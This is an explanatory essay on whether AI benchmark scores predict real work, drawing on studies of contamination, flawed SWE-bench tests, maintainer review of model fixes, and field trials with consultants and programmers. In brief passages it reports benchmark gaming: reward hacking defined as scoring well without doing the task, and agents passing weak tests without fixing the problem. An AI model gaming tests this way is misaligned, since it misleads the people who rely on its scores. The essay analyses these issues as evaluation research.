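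People also have trouble with irrelevant numbers. Around 1980, French researchers told primary-school pupils how many sheep and goats were on a ship and asked how old the captain was. Most of the children combined the numbers and gave an age. School problems nearly always contain exactly the numbers needed, so children learn to use them all. A model trained on such problems could easily learn to do the same.

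Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that they would not expect a grade-school student who understood the math to do worse when only the names changed, but they did not test any students. A smart high-school student would very probably get the kiwi problem right, but we don't know how many points such students would lose on the full set.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a LessWrong post, repeated the test with frontier models of 2026 and found smaller drops than in the 2024 results. The original templates have been public for some time, so newer models may have trained on similar problems. Ruling that out would require testing them with a new kind of distraction.

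### Reworded exam questions

School exams cover much more than arithmetic. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (March 2026), Reddy M and Karmakar tested six models in three experiments, using questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects.

In the first, they searched the web for 513 of the questions. They counted a question as contaminated if the results contained the correct answer and more than 30 per cent of the question's eight-word phrases, and 13.8 per cent were contaminated. They estimated that contamination had raised scores by about 4 points. But they calculated that figure by multiplying reported accuracy by the contamination rate and then by 0.4, so it is more an assumption than a measurement.

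The second experiment tested wording by having GPT-4o rewrite 100 other questions in two ways. The paraphrases asked the same question in different words. The indirect versions also described key people or things instead of naming them. For example, a question about Napoleon might ask about the French emperor who lost at Waterloo.

| Model | Original | Paraphrased | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.8% | 67.7% | 59.4% |
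| GPT-4o-mini | 52.9% | 46.9% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2% | 33.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7% | 57.3% | 61.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.1% | 63.5% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 83.3% | 69.8% | 68.8% |
| **Average** | **61.5%** | **56.4%** | **54.5%** |

Scores dropped by an average of 7.0 points on the indirect questions. Qwen3-235B had the best score on the originals but lost more than 14 points, while GPT-4o lost nothing. Qwen3 is the newer model, so this kind of drop did not disappear as models improved.

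There are several reasons to be very cautious about these results. An indirect question is harder for people too, since they first have to work out who it is about. GPT-4o wrote the new versions, which may have given it an advantage over the other models. Reddy M and Karmakar's breakdown by subject gives an average drop of 11.5 points rather than 7.0, though both figures should come from the same answers. DeepSeek-R1 scored 29 per cent, barely better than guessing among four choices, while its developer reported about 91 per cent on the whole benchmark. Reddy M and Karmakar attribute the model's odd results to an unusual kind of memorization, but a fault in how they collected its answers seems at least as likely.

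In the third experiment, the researchers hid one of the wrong answer choices and asked the model to write it. GPT-4o reproduced the hidden choice word for word 15.6 per cent of the time. This is fairly strong evidence of memorization because a question usually has many possible wrong answers, although some are easy to guess from the other choices.

Reddy M and Karmakar also hid a word in the question, and GPT-4o filled it in correctly 62 per cent of the time. This is much weaker evidence of memorization, because a person who has never seen a question can often guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence, and language models are trained to predict words. They combined the two tests, along with partial matches, and concluded that the models had memorized 72.5 per cent of the questions, which is almost certainly too high.

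### Following a rule from an unknown language

The first two kinds of experiment change a familiar question. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, instead gave models rules that ordinary text does not follow. The title refers to the idea that language models only link words that tend to occur together. The researchers invented languages that combine rare features with features that no known language has.

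A simpler rule than theirs would be to write ordinary English but put "the" after its noun. A model that relied only on common word sequences would keep writing "the cat", because that order is far more common in its training data than "cat the". To write "cat the" consistently, it has to use the content of the instruction.

Zimmerman and colleagues described each language in plain English and gave no examples of correct output. They tested GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama, and Qwen, running Qwen both with and without its reasoning mode, and collected 50 outputs from each for every rule. For most rules, they worded the prompt three different ways so that the results would not depend on one phrasing.

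For every rule, at least one model clearly followed it, and for most rules, most models did. Some translations matched the answer key exactly. Recall can't explain these results. Interpolation between common word sequences can't easily explain them either, because those sequences often led to the wrong output.

The researchers claim only to have shown that models can do this, not that they do it reliably or understand language as people do. They also found that familiar patterns still strongly influenced the output, which fits the kiwi problem. A model may be able to apply the right method but still follow a more familiar pattern when the two conflict. That would also explain why the same model can seem clever on one question but foolish on the next.

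The prompts also stated every rule, so these results don't show whether a model can work out an unstated one.

### Training for the test

Developers have good reasons to train models for benchmarks. Customers and investors use the scores to compare companies, and engineers need a way to tell whether a change helped. Developers can raise a score without putting test questions in the training data, which may be why leaked questions explained only part of the drops on GSM1k.

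Zhang and colleagues suggest two ways this could happen. Developers may collect training data that resembles a benchmark, or save several versions of a model during training and release the one with the best score. Choosing the best version has only a small effect by itself. If ten versions would each solve 80 per cent of such problems in the long run, the best of them would score about 81.7 per cent on GSM8k's 1,319 test problems by luck. That gain of 1.7 points can't explain a drop of 7 or 8 points, so similar training data or leaked questions probably matter more. Zhang and colleagues also tested some little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard, and many did substantially worse on the new problems.

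Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, was its chief scientist until 2024 and now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks the leading companies have a version of this problem. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025, he partly attributed the basic mistakes that high-scoring models make in ordinary use to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Researchers choose those tasks, and the ones who want good scores at release take ideas from the benchmarks. *Ilya Sutskever Spills the Beans on AGI* reports that he called these researchers the real reward hackers, a term normally used for models that score well without doing what the task was meant to test.

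Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem and becomes one of the best. The other practises for perhaps 100 hours and also does well. He expects the second student to have the better career, and he thinks today's models are like a more extreme version of the first.

The first student may learn just as quickly as the second, but we can't tell from a high score after 10,000 hours of practice. Similarly, GPT-4's AP grades were weak evidence of how well it could learn something new.

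Sutskever also has a stake in this argument. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) notes that his company has raised $3 billion and that he expects new research ideas to matter more from 2026 than making models larger. He offered the two students as an analogy, not a finding, but some of the experiments above are relevant to it.

The results from GSM1k show that practice on one kind of problem can carry over well to new problems of the same kind. Math-Shepherd is the small model Mistral 7B with extra training in math. The extra training raised the model's score from 39.1 to 82.6 per cent on the old problems and from 36.4 to 75.4 per cent on the new ones. About nine-tenths of the improvement therefore carried over to problems that neither model had seen.

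Training a model on changed problems may not help it when the change is slightly larger. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained Phi-3.5, a small model, on 10,000 problems with one extra condition. It got slightly better at other problems with one extra condition but worse at problems with two. A student who had practised that much would normally find the harder problems easier too. But this was one small model, and larger ones may learn more general methods from the same practice.

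The results for o1-preview suggest the opposite. OpenAI used a great deal of reinforcement learning to train it to reason, so it is closer to Sutskever's first student than GPT-4o is. It beat GPT-4o by 1 point on the original problems and by 14 on those with an irrelevant clause. If the training had only taught it to answer standard test questions, its lead should have been largest on the originals. That lead was small partly because both models scored close to 100 per cent, which left little room for improvement. Even so, the training helped with unfamiliar versions.

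All these measurements are of school arithmetic, but Sutskever was talking about careers. To test his claim directly, researchers could train one copy of a model on a few hundred programming-contest problems and another on every problem available, until both had the same contest score, and then compare them on an ordinary programmer's work.

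## What do benchmarks leave out of real work?

A model can do worse at work than on a benchmark even if it has memorized none of the answers, because the benchmark may leave out part of what makes the work hard. Researchers have studied this most closely in programming, where they can turn fixes to real software into test questions.

### How a repair becomes a test question

SWE-bench is a widely used benchmark of faults in 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) illustrates its tasks with an example from Pylint, a program that checks code for mistakes. One of Pylint's tools draws diagrams of how a program is organised. A user reported on GitHub that the tool ignored type hints, which are notes in the code that mark a value as text, a number or something else. The report included a short example, a picture of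 the tool's output and a line showing roughly what the output should have been.

A programmer then wrote a fix and some tests and submitted them as a pull request, a proposed change that a project's maintainers can merge (accept) or send back. The maintainers merged it, and the fix later became a benchmark task. The model receives the user's report and the project's files from before the fix, and has to write its own fix without seeing the tests. A program runs the tests, and the model gets credit only if they all pass.

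| Part of the original job | In the benchmark |
|---|---|
| Noticing the fault | A user has done it |
| Saying what should happen instead | The user's report does it |
| Deciding that the fault is worth fixing | Settled in advance |
| Getting the right version of the files | The benchmark's makers have done it |
| Finding the cause and writing a fix | Left to the model |
| Adding tests and documentation | Not marked |
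| Satisfying the maintainers | Automatic tests replace them |

The model's part is still much closer to real work than an exam question is, because the model has to find the cause among many files. But the benchmark tests only one step of the job, so a score of 60 per cent doesn't mean the model could do 60 per cent of a programmer's work.

The choice of tasks also makes the benchmark tidier. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), a larger collection of the same type, includes the instructions for a filter that checks whether each report makes clear what a correct solution should look like.

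To make SWE-bench Verified, a 2024 subset of SWE-bench, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and selected 500. Removing vague tasks makes the scoring fairer, but it also removes the tasks most like real work with loose instructions, such as sorting out a stockroom before a delivery.

### Short requests and unfamiliar projects

People who use coding agents rarely write as carefully as the Pylint user did. *RealSWE* (2026) studied a large collection of real exchanges between developers and agents and found that the requests were short and informal, while benchmark reports are typically long and detailed. The share of tasks that agents solved was 6.4 percentage points lower on average when the requests were realistic.

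That is a fairly small loss, perhaps because an agent can work out many missing details by reading the code. But even a short request indicates that something is wrong, so the result doesn't show whether the agent would have noticed the fault by itself.

Knowledge of the project may matter more. In a small experiment in METR's time-horizon study, contractors with relevant skills took 5 to 18 times as long as the project's maintainers on five issues from one of METR's own projects. One issue required only simple comments in ten files. It took a maintainer about five minutes and a contractor 93. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 made about 30 attempts at it between them, and all of them failed.

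The models did roughly as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. They knew the programming tools better than the contractors did but had trouble with the wider context of the project. A student with a summer job is also slow at first but learns the project over the summer, while a model without long-term memory has to start again each time.

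This also makes human baselines hard to interpret. SWE-bench Verified includes estimates of how long each fix would take an engineer who had spent a few hours learning the code. METR's contractors tried four tasks estimated at under 15 minutes, and took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. METR used the estimates to calculate a time horizon of 1.2 minutes for a November 2023 version of GPT-4, compared with 8.6 minutes on METR's own tasks. At least part of that difference arises because the estimates were too low for someone new to the code.

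### How messy is the task?

METR also studied many of these omissions together by listing 16 features that make real tasks messy, such as mistakes that can't be undone, surroundings that change while the agent works, and unstated marking criteria. Its researchers gave each of about a hundred tasks one point for every feature it had.

The tasks averaged 3.2 points for messiness, and none scored above 8. The researchers estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. All their tasks were therefore in the tidier half of the scale, although they had designed most of them to be realistic.

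For each additional point, models succeeded about 8 percentage points less often than the length of the task would predict. If that trend stayed linear, models would succeed about 55 percentage points less often on a task with 10 points than on an average task of the same length. Nobody has tested this, and a straight line is only a rough approximation even within the range that METR studied.

The researchers had picked features that they expected to cause models trouble, which probably made the relation look stronger. Another experiment showed how hard such features are to predict. The researchers took a task about finding a fact in a folder of research papers and replaced the file and folder names with meaningless ones. People's average time rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but o1's success rate rose from 34 to 50 per cent. The original question had mentioned an "AR report", and o1 often searched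 for exactly those words, found nothing because the file used a slightly different name, and guessed. The new question didn't include the phrase, so o1 searched more widely.

Models have also improved at messy tasks. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the tidier group. But models still did worse on messy tasks than you would expect from their scores on tidy ones.

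### Would the maintainers accept the code?

The best evidence is on what automatic marking misses, because people can review the same work that a program has marked. METR's *Research Update* (2025) did this with 18 real issues from two large open-source projects. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the original programmers' tests 38 per cent of the time, give or take 19 points. METR then reviewed 15 of its attempts by hand and found none that the projects could merge as they were.

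Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one had a fault in its main function that the tests had missed. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish each of these four, about a third of the time the original maintainers took for a typical issue. The agent's work was useful but unfinished, yet it would count as complete if scored only by the tests.

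These projects have very high standards, and METR's own staff did the reviewing. METR (2026) therefore ran a larger study with four active maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects. The maintainers reviewed 296 fixes by five models, covering 95 issues, and 47 fixes by people, without being told which were which.

The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of the human fixes, all of which their projects had already merged. So a rejection doesn't always mean a fix is bad. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34 per cent into 50 per cent.

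After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was still 24 points lower on average than the automatic score, compared with 35 points lower without it. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests. Some of their objections were about style, but they also rejected fixes that broke other code or did not solve the reported problem.

The models had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer normally gets comments and can revise the work. However, METR's instruction to the maintainers to overlook missing tests helped the models. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so maintainers would probably accept more work from the much stronger models of late 2026. Acceptance rates seemed to be rising more slowly than test scores, but METR considers this weak evidence, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR counted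 only models that were the best available when released.

### When the test is wrong

Tests can also fail good work. The programmer who fixed Pylint's diagrams created a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests load it by that name, which does not appear in the user's report. A model could fix the diagrams correctly and get no credit because it gave its function another name.

OpenAI found this example in an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent.

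| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests require a particular way of writing the fix | 35.5% |
| Tests check for things that the task doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

In an example of the second fault, a programmer fixed three problems with a mathematical function in one pull request. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described problem and failed on the other two.

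The audit found faults in 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the benchmark. A model that solved every other task but failed all of these would score about 84 per cent. The best reported score was already 80.9 per cent, which left little room to measure real progress.

METR had checked for the same problem and found much less of it. Its maintainers reviewed failed fixes for 27 issues and found a valid fix for only one. The two results are compatible. OpenAI selected tasks that a strong model often failed and checked whether the tests were fair, whereas METR checked whether particular fixes were good, and a model can write a bad fix for a task with unfair tests.

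Unfair tests also reward models for remembering the software they are tested on. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a setting called `edit_only` that the task did not explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the setting had appeared in a later version of the software. A model that worked out its own solution without that setting would have failed. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, and Epoch AI's page on the benchmark now labels it "Flawed".

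In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) used two language models to look for tests that require details the task doesn't state. The top 30 submissions to SWE-bench Verified solved 31 per cent of the flagged tasks and 88 per cent of the rest. The flagged tasks may be harder in other ways too, but the large gap fits OpenAI's finding. This support is useful because OpenAI has an interest in blaming the test when its models fail.

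Other tests are too easy to pass. In one task, a charting program has to handle missing values in two inputs. The test only covers cases where both inputs have missing values, so a fix that fails when just one does can still pass. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) cites an earlier finding that agents could pass 5.3 per cent of SWE-bench Verified tasks without fixing the reported problem. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) reports that success rates on the original SWE-bench fell by more than half once researchers removed results that depended on leaked solutions or weak tests.

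OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the tasks broken, and software engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

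A model that scores 80 per cent must have passed some of those broken tasks. It may have guessed an unstated detail, remembered it, or passed a weak test with an incomplete fix. Readers can't tell which from the score alone, so the score could be higher or lower than the model's ability warrants.

OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new benchmarks from scratch. That may not be enough to prevent unclear instructions. *TestJack* (2026) found them in 29 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, even though the benchmark's authors had written and reviewed the instructions themselves.

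Vague instructions are normal at work, where people can ask what was meant or make a sensible choice that the boss accepts. In a benchmark, they are unfair if the model can't ask questions and the tests accept only one interpretation. To measure practical competence, a benchmark needs loosely stated goals and either someone to answer the model's questions or a grader who accepts any reasonable solution.

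### What a review of 445 benchmarks found

Similar weaknesses are common outside programming. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks published at six leading conferences up to 2024. A team of 29 experts recorded what each was meant to measure, what tasks it used and how it scored them.

| Feature | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines the ability it measures | 78.2% |
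| Gives evidence that it measures that ability | 53.4% |
| Compares models with people | 32.4% |
| Compares results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uses statistical tests or reports uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Marks at least some answers by exact match | 81.3% |

Nearly half of the benchmarks' definitions of what they measured were contested, so only about two in five benchmarks stated a widely agreed one. Two-thirds of the benchmarks gave no human baseline. Without one, nobody can say whether a score is typical of a high-school student, a professional or neither.

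Many benchmarks also reuse human exams or other existing material, which can have hidden limits. For example, writers of no-calculator exams choose numbers that are easy to work with. Bean and colleagues point out that a model's score on such questions would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without submitting them to a conference. The experts also relied on judgment, and they agreed only moderately on the 46 papers that two of them read. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but so few benchmarks use complete real-world tasks that some disagreement would hardly matter.

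### What would a more realistic benchmark cost?

| Change | What it adds | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Experts review the work | Finds work that passes tests but isn't usable | Paid time for every attempt, and experts disagree |
| Authors write new tasks and keep them private | Makes memorized answers less likely | Outsiders can't check the tasks for faults |
| Requests are vague, but the model can ask questions | Tests whether it can work out the goal | Markers must judge many different solutions |
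| People do the same tasks | Shows what a score means | METR needed about 460 attempts for 286 usable timings |
| Tasks belong to a large existing project | Tests whether the model can learn the context | Fewer and longer tasks, so less certain scores |

Expert review has the strongest support, because METR compared it directly with automatic marking. Researchers have shown that omitting the other features can affect scores, but not how much more accurately a benchmark would predict real work with all of them.

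Good reviewers are hard to replace with cheaper ones. When METR had people mark attempts at its own five issues, maintainers averaged 3.5 minutes per attempt and contractors averaged 8. The maintainers' marks also agreed much more closely. At the maintainers' pace, marking one attempt at each of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks would take about 29 hours, and someone would have to repeat the work for every new model.

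OpenAI uses experts to grade GDPval, a set of professional tasks written by people in each field. A cheaper approach is to run automatic tests on all the work and have experts review a sample. If they would accept half of the work that passes, a score of 70 per cent means about 35 per cent is usable. That share may differ for the next model, so the experts would need to keep reviewing new samples.

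None of these changes tests whether a model notices that something needs doing. To test that, researchers have to put a model in charge of something and see what it overlooks, as Andon Labs did with its shops. Such a test can take months.

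## What happened when people used these models for real tasks?

A model like GPT-4 may help someone who can do a job even if it can't do the job alone. The person does much of the work that benchmarks don't test by noticing what needs doing, explaining it to the model, and throwing away bad output. To measure this help, researchers compare people who have a model with similar people who don't.

### Consultants with GPT-4

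*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with the version of GPT-4 available at the end of April 2023. The 758 participants worked for Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy that hires about 1 per cent of applicants. The researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to use it well.

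About half of the consultants developed a new shoe. They answered up to 18 questions, with tasks such as listing ten ideas for a neglected sport or market, dividing customers into groups, and drafting a press release. The researchers had checked that GPT-4 answered such questions well when given simple prompts. Three people graded each answer from 1 to 10.

| Shoe exercise | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
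|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Questions completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Time to reach the last question | 84 minutes | 61 minutes | 65 minutes |

The consultants with GPT-4 worked faster and produced better answers. Those who had done worse on an earlier exercise without AI gained the most, but the stronger half also improved.

GPT-4 probably improved the complete answers more than the ideas in them. When design students with experience in footwear rated only the creativity of individual shoe ideas, GPT-4 raised the ratings by 12 to 14 per cent, compared with 30 to 34 per cent for overall quality. Three of the same students later graded all 18 answers and found even larger gains than the original graders had.

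The other consultants had to decide which of a company's brands had the most potential. They received notes from interviews with company staff and a spreadsheet that looked complete, but the notes contained details that changed the answer. The researchers designed the case so that GPT-4 would reach the wrong conclusion if someone simply gave it the instructions and the files.

| Brand exercise | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
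|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence, as graded (1 to 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

These figures imply that at least one in six of the consultants who would have been right on their own got the answer wrong because they used GPT-4. In the group with training, the share was more than one in four. The difference between the two GPT-4 groups could be due to chance, but the training did not teach people when to distrust the model.

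The graders who marked the recommendations for coherence did not know the right answer. They gave higher marks to those written with GPT-4, even among the wrong ones. A manager who judged the recommendations by how well they were argued would have preferred the ones written with GPT-4, which were wrong more often. Teachers had the same difficulty with GPT-4's essays, because they could infer little about the quality of the ideas from good writing.

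This was only one case, and the researchers chose it because GPT-4 failed at it. We can't estimate from it how often consultants meet such cases, or from the shoe exercise how often GPT-4 would help. But both exercises resembled the consultants' normal work and were meant to be about equally complex. Many consultants didn't realise they were using GPT-4 on a problem it got wrong. They couldn't have predicted the failure from its exam scores, which were the same in both exercises.

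Newer models might well solve the brand case. To find out whether consultants still rely on AI too much, researchers would then need a new case that those models get wrong.

### Support staff with an older model

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 customer-support workers whose company gave them an AI assistant. The assistant suggested replies to customers, which the workers could ignore. The company introduced it gradually, so the researchers could compare workers who already had it with those who did not.

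Workers using the assistant resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour on average. In an earlier version of the study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported gains of 14 per cent on average and 34 per cent for new and low-skilled workers. Less experienced workers also did better work. The most experienced and skilled workers became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell a little.

The researchers think the assistant passed on the habits of the best workers. A new employee who doesn't know how to calm an angry customer gets a suggested reply close to what a good colleague would have written. The best workers gain little, and may sometimes accept a suggestion worse than what they would have written. There was also some evidence that workers learned from the suggestions, so part of the benefit may last without the tool.

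The study's first draft came out less than six weeks after GPT-4, so the workers must have used an older model. Business Data Solutions' *Brynjolfsson, Li & Raymond — Generative AI at Work* (2026), a summary of the study, describes the assistant as based on GPT-3. Aschenbrenner's ladder puts GPT-3 at the level of an elementary-school pupil and GPT-4 at that of a smart high schooler. Yet the GPT-3 assistant made new workers about a third more productive, while GPT-4 made elite consultants worse at choosing a brand. The two jobs are too different to compare the models directly, but the results show that a model's place on the ladder is a poor guide to how much it will help with a particular job.

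### Novices in a laboratory

Models do very well on written biology tests, and the leading ones have outscored experts on some. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models help beginners with practical laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

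Four people in the group with models (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five (6.6 per cent) in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.759). But *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tests from about 5 to over 17 per cent.

The laboratory trial could have missed a moderate benefit from the models, because only nine people finished in total. After combining results from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that having a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a modest harm and a large benefit. They did this analysis after seeing the main result, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned. The models available in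 late 2026 are stronger and could give a different result.

### Programmers who knew their projects

If a model's help depends on whether the user can spot its mistakes, experienced programmers working on their own projects should benefit a great deal. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) with 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years.

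The programmers listed real tasks they wanted to do and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or banned AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent. They could also choose any other tool, or work without AI if they thought it wouldn't help. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

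| Estimate | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Programmers' forecast | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The programmers took longer with AI, but still believed afterwards that it had saved them time. They misjudged the effect of AI even though they were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longest, with a correlation of about 0.6 between their forecasts and the actual times.

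Screen recordings suggest that, with AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output, checking it, and doing nothing visible on the screen. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code it wrote.

The programmers also lost more time on tasks they knew well. Someone who has worked on a project for five years may know immediately which file to change, while the model has to find it among more than a million lines of code. Programmers reported that the AI did not use unwritten knowledge about the project, such as why an odd piece of code has to stay. They could judge the model's work well, but could often have done it themselves in the time it took to ask for it and check it.

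Inexperience with the tools doesn't seem to explain the slowdown. Fewer than half of the programmers had used Cursor before, but those who had were slowed down by a similar amount, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. But Becker and colleagues warn that 16 people are too few to establish any one explanation. They expect AI could save a lot of time on small new projects, or for programmers who don't know the code.

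The size of the slowdown is also uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. According to METR (2025), a much more robust lesson is that people are bad at estimating how much time AI saves them. This matters for surveys in which workers report large gains, because these programmers would have reported a 20 per cent gain.

### When programmers refused to work without AI

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) reported that AI now reduced the time per task by 18 per cent for the returning programmers and by 4 per cent for the new ones. The confidence intervals ran from a 38 per cent reduction to a 9 per cent increase for the returning group, and from a 15 per cent reduction to a 9 per cent increase for the new one, so both include the possibility of no effect.

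METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and lower pay probably put off others. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it.

If programmers keep some tasks out of an experiment, it could miss much of the time AI saves. Suppose a programmer has eight tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and two that take two hours each with AI and twenty without. All ten take 20 hours with AI and 56 without, so AI saves 64 per cent of the time. If the programmer leaves out the two tasks that AI speeds up, the experiment finds no saving.

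A blogger's reanalysis of the data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), found a 6 per cent speedup overall, but 12 per cent on tasks where programmers had expected AI to save a lot of time. Nobody has formally reviewed this analysis, but it fits METR's suspicion that the missing tasks were the ones where AI would have helped most.

METR believes AI was probably helping programmers more by early 2026 than a year before, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much more. The first trial found a slowdown among particular programmers using the models of early 2025, so it is not evidence that current models slow programmers down.

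### More code than software

Even if AI saves time on each task, the company or customer may not get much more finished work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied this with data from 2022 to 2026 on more than 100,000 programmers who use GitHub. The data cover three kinds of tool. Autocomplete, such as the early GitHub Copilot, suggests code as the programmer types. Interactive agents, such as Claude Code, edit files while the programmer watches. Autonomous agents, such as OpenAI's Codex when it runs remotely, take a whole task and return a proposed change.

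The researchers compared programmers who adopted these tools with similarly active programmers in the same week of the previous year. They looked at several stages of the work, from lines of code to releases (numbered versions of a program that people can install). A commit is a set of changes that a programmer saves with a short description.

| Output | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool (1 = before) |
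|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Programmers produced 17 times as much code but only 30 per cent more releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute much of this difference to the work people still do between writing code and releasing it. Someone has to decide what to build, review the changes, and make sure they work together. If an agent writes twice as many changes but the same two people have to review them, unreviewed changes pile up.

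Their model describes how extra work at one stage raises output at the next:

*G* = (*θA*^*ρ* + 1 − *θ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

Here *A* is the factor by which work arriving from the previous stage increases, and *G* is the factor by which output increases if people put in no extra effort. *θ* sets how strongly output depends on the arriving work. If it is 0.5, a 1 per cent increase in code initially raises output by 0.5 per cent. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily more arriving work can make up for a shortage of human effort. A low value means the two are needed together.

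The researchers estimated that *σ* is 0.25, so *ρ* is −3. If *θ* is 0.5, twice as much code raises the next stage's output by 21 per cent, and ten times as much raises it by 26 per cent. Unlimited code would add almost nothing more. But programmers who spend less time writing code can spend more time reviewing it, so the limit is probably less strict than this calculation suggests.

The table also exaggerates how much useful work is lost between writing code and releasing it. Lines of code are a poor measure of output, since AI can write a longer program than necessary. Each release may also contain more improvements than before, which a count of releases would not show. And a 30 per cent increase in releases would be a large gain in most industries. But code that passes its tests often isn't good enough for a project's maintainers to accept, so it makes sense that review would hold up releases.

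Use of new software did not rise either. The researchers looked at four places where people get apps and programs, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. New apps became more common overall from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. A growing share of new apps had hardly any users. The new apps may be worse, or people may need longer to find them. The data also leave out software that companies build for their own use, where the benefits could be larger.

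This was not a randomized experiment, and people may adopt a tool just as they start a busy project. The researchers checked for this by applying the same method to coding tools without AI and by comparing their autocomplete results with an earlier field experiment. Other estimates are much lower. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI writes 29 per cent of new Python functions in the United States but has raised programmers' online code contributions by only 3.6 per cent. The 3.6 per cent figure appears to be an average that includes people who use AI very little, which would explain part of the difference.

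### Who can check the answer?

These results become easier to compare if we count the time that a person spends checking. Suppose a task takes someone *T* minutes alone. Asking a model to do it and checking the result takes *c* minutes, and the result is usable with probability *p*. If it isn't usable, the person does the task from the beginning. The expected time with the model is

*c* + (1 − *p*)*T*

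so the model saves time only if *c* is less than *pT*.

A repair might take 30 minutes for a programmer who knows the project and two hours for one who doesn't. If asking the model and checking its work takes 20 minutes, and the work is usable 40 per cent of the time, the expert averages 38 minutes with the model, 27 per cent longer than without it. The newcomer averages 92 minutes, a saving of 23 per cent. If the work is usable 80 per cent of the time, the expert saves time too, averaging 26 minutes. This would explain why METR's programmers were slowed most on familiar tasks, and why better models might have made them faster.

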